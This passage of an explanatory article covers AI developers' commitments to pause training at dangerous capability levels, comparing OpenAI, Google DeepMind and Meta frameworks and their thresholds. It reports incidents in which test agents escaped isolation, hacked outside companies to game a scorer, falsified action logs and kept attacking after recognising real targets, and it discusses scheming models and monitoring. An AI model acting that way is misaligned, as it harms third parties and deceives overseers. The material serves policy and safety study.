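# Commitments to pause AI training at critical capability levels

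## What a commitment to pause training is

A commitment to pause training is a developer's promise, made in advance, that if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability before the protections are ready, the developer will stop training it until they are. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to "halt further development" of any model that reaches a Critical level of capability until the company has specified safeguards adequate to that level. Critical is the higher of the framework's two danger levels. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

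Companies wrote most of these promises between 2023 and 2025, about models nobody had yet built. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### Training, checkpoints and deployment

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and training is the process that sets them. In pretraining, usually the first and largest stage, the model predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

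RL carries different risks from pretraining, in which a model only makes predictions. During RL, a model often runs code and uses software tools on the company's own computers, so it can do damage long before its training ends. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had long counted its largest RL runs among its riskiest work for this reason.

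Engineers save the weights at intervals during a training run, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Their main purpose is to keep a hardware failure from wiping out weeks of work, but they also make a training pause practical. Testers can load a checkpoint and measure what the half-trained model can do, which is how a company might discover a dangerous ability mid-run. A company that stops a run can resume it from the last checkpoint, so a pause delays the model and leaves chips idle but doesn't destroy the model. Pausing doesn't remove an existing danger, because the last checkpoint is a working model that staff can still run or a thief can copy.

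Deployment means putting a model to use. External deployment, which most people call release, gives customers or the public access. Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff and systems. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that employees may connect a model in internal use to the wider internet, to the company's Slack messages, and to its code and infrastructure. So an unreleased model may have more access to sensitive systems than a released one.

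### If-then commitments

Companies usually make these promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The promises tend to take the form of what a September 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment, development or both until they are. A company can adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a regulator can impose one. These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if a particular danger appears.

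In the primer's example, the "if" is a tripwire capability, the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. If a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching. The developer may also store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's trained refusals. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should neither deploy the model nor store it.

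The storage rule also restricts training. Every training run stores checkpoints, so a developer that is not allowed to keep a model past the tripwire cannot finish training one without breaking the rule. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore expects that developers would have to pause when they saw warning signs of approaching the tripwire, before any model had crossed it.

Many if-then commitments do not require a pause in training. For example, a developer can promise to withhold a dangerous model from customers without promising anything about training it.

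### Release holds, pauses, moratoriums and pacing

News coverage and company announcements often treat several different measures as the same thing. The mildest is a release hold, in which a company finishes or nearly finishes a model but decides not to release it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users. A release hold doesn't limit training, so the company can keep training the held model or a stronger one.

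A pause on one model stops that model's training but not the company's other work. OpenAI's halt clause appears to be of this type. The company could still move its chips and staff to a sibling model that will soon have the same ability. A commitment can close this gap by covering every model of similar or greater capability, as one clause of Anthropic's 2025 policy did.

A company-wide pause covers all of a developer's frontier training, meaning its work on the most capable models. OpenAI came close to one in autumn 2026. IT之家 reported that a research model in training got around its network isolation on 20 September and gained limited internet access, and that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The stoppage covered more than one model and was unrelated to a release date.

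Holding a model back is different from stopping its training, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have described debates over both. In November 2026 they said the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. Neither company had adopted either option as a general policy.

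A moratorium applies to a whole industry, so no single company's framework can bring it about. Governments would normally have to impose it, or all the main developers would have to agree to it. It removes one worry about a company pausing alone, that a rival will use the time to pull ahead, but only if all the main developers take part.

Pacing is weaker than any of the training pauses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work and outside checks can keep up, which Amodei specified "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.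 *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland's reply for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for the pause that Amodei rejects. It says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The two disagree mainly about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough.

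A company's name for a measure is a poor guide to whether it is a training pause. In an August 2026 announcement with "pacing" in the title, OpenAI reported a two-week stop to RL on its latest models intended for deployment, which is a training pause by any ordinary definition.

### From an open letter to company policies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the best-known early call for a pause. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all AI labs for a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to step in. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* explained that the institute was not asking labs to halt all AI research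 or withdraw products already on the market.

No leading lab stopped. Amodei argued in 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. He says the models were too weak to deceive, cheat or mount cyberattacks in any serious way, so there was little to study. That is disputable, since the letter proposed that labs and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols. But the objection is much weaker against an if-then commitment. The developer stops only when a model has the worrying ability, so there is something to study, and the commitment specifies the work required before training restarts.

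METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of company frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under its training rule, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, only models that scored "high" or below after protections could be "developed further", so OpenAI had to pause development of any model that still scored "critical".

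The idea spread internationally in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul that 16 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, had agreed to voluntary commitments. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and define thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. Their strongest commitment, in the text reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

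That wording plainly includes development, but the rest of the text gives each company a lot of discretion. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. They commit to assessing risks before every deployment, but during training only "as appropriate". The text also doesn't specify what should happen to a partly trained model or when work on it could restart. The Seoul commitments are closer to a promise to write a pause commitment than to a pause commitment itself.

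More organisations later signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the British government last updated its page for the commitments in February 2025 to add them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six of the 20 eventual signatories as having published no framework by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published something, but not a framework for severe risks from frontier models.

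That left 12 companies with frameworks, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares. METR lists conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development as separate elements. In the latest edition, from December 2025, nine of the 12 policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Those eight belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Amazon, xAI and Naver set conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA set them only for halting development, and Cohere sets neither.

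Eight is probably a generous count. Microsoft clearly commits to pausing both development and deployment when it meets a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. G42, an Emirati company, promises to pause further development if it cannot reach the required level of security, but only to restrict deployment if its protections against misuse fall short. For Google DeepMind, METR relies on a passage about when the company will consider a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". A reader can infer that unacceptable risk means stopping, but the passage contains no promise to stop. The count also predates February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise.

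### What a commitment has to contain

A commitment that could stop a training run needs five things: a trigger, a way to detect it, a defined stop, a condition for resuming, and someone able to check compliance. Few published commitments specify all five.

The trigger should describe an ability concretely enough that two people with the same test results would mostly agree on whether the model has it. OpenAI's description of a Critical cyber model is a fair attempt at this. Microsoft's trigger, "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate," leaves nearly everything to the judgement of whoever makes the decision.

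Detection means testing checkpoints on a schedule during training, with enough effort to bring out the model's full capabilities. A company that tests only before release will learn that a model met the trigger only after training is over. A policy can include one part of a pause commitment without the others. METR credits NVIDIA's policy with a condition for halting development, but found that it has neither capability thresholds nor a commitment on when to run tests.

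A commitment to pause development needs to define what will stop, because "development" could cover pretraining, RL, evaluation, internal use, or work on the next model. Without that definition, it is unclear whether a company that suspends RL but continues pretraining has kept its promise.

A commitment to pause also needs a condition for ending the pause. Without one, the company would either resume training when the pause became inconvenient or never resume. Meta commits not to develop a critical-risk model further until it has identified adequate mitigations, and Microsoft will wait "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". Neither company says what evidence would show that its condition has been met.

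It is harder for outsiders to verify a pause in training than a pause in release. Anyone can see whether a product is on sale, but a training run takes place inside a data centre, and outsiders normally learn that it has stopped only if the company tells them. All 12 policies that METR surveyed address accountability, but METR's category includes internal as well as external oversight, and statements of intent as well as arrangements already in place.

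## Why the commitment does not depend on plans to release the model

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in-house, can put the public at risk. A safety policy that applies only when a company releases a model assumes that the model can't do serious harm before then. Most product safety rules also take effect at the point of sale. Carmakers crash-test a new car before they sell it, which is early enough because an unsold car endangers almost nobody. METR instead compares AI developers with researchers who study dangerous pathogens and with the developers of nuclear technology, who must take strong precautions long before anyone uses the result.

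This argument only partly supports a training pause, because the last checkpoint still exists after training stops. How much a pause helps depends on how the harm would occur.

### What a halt would change

Theft shows the limits of a halt most clearly, because a company cannot recover a stolen checkpoint by stopping training and deleting its own copy. If no theft has happened yet, a halt can only keep the weights from becoming more worth stealing while the company improves its security. This still helps, because training is harder to undo than public release or internal use. METR points out that a company can end the risk from those uses by withdrawing the model from the public or cutting off its own staff. But once the company has trained a model, it has to guard the weights for as long as it keeps them.

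Pausing training does not stop employees from misusing a model they can already access. METR worries about staff acting for ideological or practical reasons, and more broadly about a few people secretly deciding how to use a very powerful model. Employees may also face fewer obstacles than customers. To measure a model's capabilities, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and an employee with access to that version could use all of its abilities. The remedies are tight access controls and regular audits, which a company can introduce without stopping training.

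A halt helps most against harm that the model itself causes during training or testing. In RL the model runs code and uses tools, so stopping RL ends those actions at once. It also stops training from rewarding bad behaviour, which can make that behaviour more common. But testers also give the model tools, often with its usual protections switched off so that they can see its full abilities. A company that stops training but continues testing therefore still faces the risk of harm during tests.

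A halt to training doesn't affect staff who already rely on a model for everyday work, because they can keep using a saved checkpoint. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three ways in which internal use differs from public release: companies configure the model differently, give it more privileged access, and apply it to higher-stakes work. Internal models also don't receive the public criticism that pushes companies to fix released products. METR has tried to study the risk from internal use directly. In a podcast recorded in May 2026, Rob Wiblin said a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic for METR. The tester's job was to imagine being an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and work out how to get away with running a rogue copy inside the company.

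The remaining risk is that a company uses the model to build its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two ways this could cause harm. A company might unknowingly hand its AI research to a model that is scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could gather access and resources as it worked, and might even be doing the safety research. Alternatively, automated research might advance so fast inside one company that the company gained enormous power before governments or the public noticed. Pausing only that model's training prevents neither outcome, because its last checkpoint can still write code for the next model. A company-wide pause on frontier training reduces the risk because, although research can continue, the company does not use the results to train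 a stronger model.

Stix and colleagues also argue that a company whose model can do its researchers' work may prefer to keep that model to itself, possibly for as long as the model is in use, because researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. In that case, a rule that takes effect at release would never apply to the model.

### High and Critical capability

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical-level model as well as before release, "irrespective of deployment plans". This is because such a model could create "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks. OpenAI must protect the model's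 weights during development, but most other safeguards can wait until release.

The framework's examples suggest that the safeguards can't wait for release because a Critical model could do great damage with very few users. Novelty alone doesn't explain the urgency, since a new kind of threat might still need millions of users before it did much damage. A biology model at the High level helps novices make known weapons, so the danger grows with the number of people who can use it, and a company has few staff compared with the public. For a cybersecurity model at the Critical level, OpenAI fears a catastrophe from "unilateral actors" who hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself. If one person with one copy could do that, withholding the model from customers offers little protection. The threat doesn't have to come from a customer or even a person, and OpenAI writes that its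 approach to Critical models must withstand malicious insiders, malicious outsiders and misaligned models.

In practice, the framework depends on release plans more than the word "irrespective" suggests. OpenAI's duty to test applies mainly to models that it plans to release and to significant agents that it deploys internally. OpenAI tests a checkpoint of a model still in development if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk. A research model that OpenAI planned neither to release nor to deploy internally might therefore reach the Critical level without OpenAI having been required to test it.

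The High level also leaves gaps in the safeguards on internal use. In cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before it deploys a High model internally on a large scale. In AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. So OpenAI may build its next model with the help of one that substantially speeds up its researchers, as long as it protects the weights.

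OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the rewriting was under way. By then, OpenAI already thought that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best evidence that unreleased models can harm outsiders is an incident from July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, played a smaller part.

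According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in training, during RL runs that the company started in May and June for several research models it had no plans to release. In these runs and the later tests, OpenAI ran the models as agents, meaning copies that use software tools and act over many steps. For many of the tasks, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but agents found ways to get both.

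Staff had several chances to discover what the agents were doing. One team noticed some of this behaviour in late May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that a monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to similar activity in a cybersecurity test, and that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

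By the next day, agents had reached the internet again. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, using login credentials that other people had left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion a day later, and announced this publicly on 21 July.

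The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. This falls far short of severe harm as the framework defines it, but a model that would never have reached a release check carried out most of a break-in at another company.

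OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days at the company examining what had happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated when OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model and 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

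According to METR, many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete as intended, so agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and took part anyway. Some also falsified parts of the record of their actions. In every case METR examined, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not a human overseer.

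METR was open about the limits of its work. Its investigators could not run the research model themselves, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says any important redactions are marked. METR also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

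That last limit matters because a training pause helps only if training contributed to the harm. The only evidence on this comes from OpenAI. It reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as the run went on, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also increased. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

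OpenAI's promise to halt training would probably not have helped in this incident. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra, which OpenAI later classed as Critical for cybersecurity, was not involved. OpenAI's August account does not describe the research model as Critical either. The incident therefore supports the idea that a model can be dangerous before release, but it also suggests that OpenAI set the trigger for its promise too high, or at least needed a second trigger based on how a model behaves.

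### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on a search of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, they did have internet access, so they did not have to break out of the environment as OpenAI's models had.

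The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data, and it kept going after its reasoning had identified the company as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so that it was available. The model had considered that the internet might be real, but then talked itself out of the idea.
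- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making models act as their developers intend. That seems fair for a model that had good reason to think it was in a simulation, but less fair for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it was not in one.

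Less is known about Meta's case. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service during a test, after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Irregular said this was the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed and denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

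Reuters also relayed a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1. Weiss (2026) reported that Meta had put that model into public preview on 9 July, so this may not be a case of an unreleased model. A mistake in the same firm's test environment led to both companies' incidents, so they are not independent evidence of how often containment fails. They do show that a test can endanger outsiders whether or not the company has released the model. Unwanted behaviour is also not confined to one contractor's tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against the clear intentions of their developers or users.

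### Whether containment could make a halt unnecessary

One objection is that companies should instead contain their models better and continue training. A model may pose no threat if it is monitored in a well-sealed environment and its weights are secure, so the argument goes that a company needs to halt training only where containment fails.

OpenAI's findings support this view. The company had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the July tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it, and found that attacks could be more than 100 times less frequent when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. In that respect, a model can be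 safer in a public product than in the laboratory. OpenAI has also resumed training under tighter containment. After a two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale work, and it restarted a large RL run on 28 August.

OpenAI already concedes the principle in its framework, since it promises to halt only until it has specified adequate safeguards. The remaining dispute is whether a company may keep training while it believes its containment is good enough, or must stop until it has shown this.

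For models that are skilled at hacking, the events of July favour stopping first. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed. The agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about, and an exceptional ability to find such flaws is what makes a cybersecurity model Critical. It is hard to see how a company could be confident in a barrier when the model behind it may be better at finding flaws than the people who built it. Better monitoring helps only if someone acts on it, and in May and June OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let the work continue. The new controls did not hold completely either. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, the research model got around its network isolation, as IT之家 reported.

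Containment also does not fully address some of the other risks. Strong security can protect weights from thieves and limit what insiders do, but even a perfectly contained model can speed up the development of a more dangerous one if the company uses the model's output.

### Whether a training rule misses the greater danger

One could also object that a rule about training stops the wrong activity, because internal use may be more dangerous. A model in training usually works on set exercises in a sandbox, while a model in internal use may work on the company's real code with real credentials, and many employees may depend on it. If so, a company could keep its promise to halt training and still leave most of the risk in place.

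The July incident partly supports this. The agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so the attack could still have happened if OpenAI had halted training on 7 July but let the tests go ahead. An earlier halt might have helped. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model had been in training during the weeks when agents could reach the internet and leave one another messages. If OpenAI had stopped those runs in late May, when staff first saw the behaviour, the model would have had less opportunity to learn it, though nobody can say whether that would have prevented the attack.

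Both 2025 papers recommend rules that go beyond training. METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle. Stix and colleagues want safety frameworks to cover internal deployment explicitly. They propose that companies test for scheming before staff begin using a model, set each employee's access according to need, and create a board to oversee internal deployment. The tests, access levels and board apply to models that already exist, so they complement a limit on training, which is the only one of these measures that prevents a more capable model from being created.

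In OpenAI's framework, the section on Critical models has "internal use" in its heading, but the response it lists is to halt further development. The framework does not specify whether staff must also stop using the existing checkpoint. After the July incident, OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to its own researchers, though the halt clause did not clearly require these steps.

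## Which capabilities trigger a pause and how they are detected during training

OpenAI promises to halt a model's development if the model reaches the Critical level in any of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. For each area, it describes two abilities, and a model with either one has reached the Critical level.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. An example is a new pathogen as bad as those that US health authorities rank as most serious, which spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. A model is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

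Two cybersecurity capabilities can trigger a pause. The first, which OpenAI found in Astra, is the ability to exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. The second is the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. A model might do this by inventing a new way to control hacked machines, even if it were worse at finding flaws.

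### The self-improvement threshold

Self-improvement is harder to judge because one of its two definitions measures how fast a company is advancing rather than what a model can do. OpenAI describes the Critical level as fully automated AI research and development. The early sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and sustains that pace for several months.

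If four weeks is a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, each generation then took about 20 weeks, and there were between two and three a year. At the threshold there would be 13 a year. If "several months" means 16 weeks, OpenAI would have produced four new generations before it could confirm the late sign. The same progress would have taken 80 weeks at the 2024 pace. The model OpenAI then had to halt would be several generations beyond the one that started the acceleration.

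A speed-up slightly below OpenAI's threshold would never count, however long it lasted. At four times the 2024 pace, a new generation of models takes five weeks, so OpenAI could complete ten in a year without meeting its lagging indicator. The model must also cause the speed-up, and OpenAI gives no method for separating the model's contribution from that of extra chips, more staff or a good idea.

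The early sign should solve the problem of delay, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman" or name a test for it. It is also unclear whether a fivefold speed-up would count if people still did part of the work, because the general description requires full automation and the late sign mentions only speed. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". That statement doesn't indicate how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

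### Thresholds at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind also calls its thresholds critical, but they mostly start lower than OpenAI's and restrict training less. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if nobody took precautions. For each level, the company recommends how securely to protect the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND on which higher numbers mean protection against more capable thieves. Google DeepMind added its own security level, 2+, which provides extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

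| Area | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | Google DeepMind's recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons (Google DeepMind adds radiological and nuclear) | Helps experts create a new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carries out new kinds of attack, without step-by-step guidance | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
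| AI research | Superhuman research agent, or a fivefold speed-up for several months | Lower level: has already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| | | Higher level: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |
| Manipulation | None | Can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | 2+ |

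Google DeepMind's levels for weapons and cyberattacks are closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical, because they concern how much a model helps an attacker. The higher of its two AI research levels resembles OpenAI's Critical. The lower one has the same weakness as OpenAI's late sign, since a model reaches it only after progress has sped up. Anthropic also has a threshold for research acceleration.

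The companies differ most in what they require during training. OpenAI would halt training of a Critical model until it had specified both safeguards and security. At Google DeepMind, only the security condition applies to training. The company requires what it calls deployment mitigations, such as trained refusals and monitoring, before external release and, for the AI research levels, before high-risk internal use, but states that it does not require them for further development. Google DeepMind may therefore keep training a model that could greatly help hackers before finishing its safeguards against misuse, as long as the model's weights are secure enough.

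Even the security condition is flexible. Google DeepMind may accept less than the recommended level if, for example, its security is at least as good as what other companies apply to similar models. It says it routinely applies safety measures throughout training, but doesn't make continued training depend on them.

Meta instead defines its thresholds by outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this approach in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Meta lists outcomes it considers intolerable and scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them. It then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. This threshold affects training because Meta's promise to halt development depends on it.

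The word "uniquely" could make Meta's threshold hard to reach, depending on what the model is compared with. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model might not count as unique. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds relative to a world without such AI, so a rival's release doesn't make those thresholds harder to reach.

### Whether the thresholds are too vague or too high

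The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High thresholds for biology and cybersecurity as vague. It points out that the biology threshold is about helping novices make weapons, but doesn't specify whether this means one novice in 10,000 or all of them. It also raises the concern that the cybersecurity threshold requires a model to automate attacks, when a model could make human hackers far more dangerous before it automated anything. It describes the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as "extremely high".

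The Critical thresholds are vague in similar ways. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", or whether a model still acts "without human intervention" if a person corrects it once in a week of work.

OpenAI's experience gives mixed evidence on whether the cybersecurity threshold is too high. Astra reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published it, so models can meet it. But the Hugging Face incident suggests that a threshold models can meet can still take effect too late.

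The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds as a workable compromise between thresholds based on training compute and thresholds based on risk. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is easy to measure, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless. A risk threshold would set a maximum probability for a given amount of harm. Aviation regulators set such limits for catastrophic failures per flight hour, using long records of well-understood faults. AI companies have no such records, so their risk estimates would be unreliable. Capabilities are more closely linked to harm than compute is, and they are easier to measure than risk.

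This is a good argument for keeping capability thresholds, but it isn't an argument against making them clearer or lower. The Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind set high thresholds, with narrower definitions, to single out the threats that need the strictest treatment, and that it applies protections before a model reaches those thresholds. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, to catch less extreme risks sooner. One of these levels covers a model that is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without further precautions, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

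That partly answers the complaint about how high the thresholds are set. However, such a model only requires a periodic risk assessment and, if necessary, more safeguards on internal use. Adequate security is still the only condition for further training. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tier but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

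### How a company turns a threshold into a test

No company can safely test whether its model would create a new pathogen or break into a power station, so testers have to use substitute tests. OpenAI does this in two stages. In the first, it runs automated tests of related abilities. It decides beforehand what score, called an indicative threshold, would suggest that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In biology, for example, the tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions about how to fix a failed laboratory procedure.

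The second stage, which OpenAI calls a deep dive, checks whether the automated scores reflect what the model can actually do. Experts try to get dangerous help from the model, outside organisations may test it, and biologists may run laboratory studies. Deep dives are slow and expensive, so only automated tests can keep up when a model changes often. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve a model frequently, sometimes without a major new training run.

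The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's senior staff, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. No score, high or low, automatically determines the outcome. But if the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend doing nothing further, so the automated tests have to be good enough to flag models that need closer study.

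A high score can also mislead if the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public.

Google DeepMind uses a similar system of early warning tests. For each Critical Capability Level, it sets a lower alert threshold that a model should reach first. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, from a service that tracks companies' documents, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. When a model reaches a threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. If the company concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may respond by changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable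 if the test was too easy, but it also means that a company can respond to a warning by changing the threshold that triggered it.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

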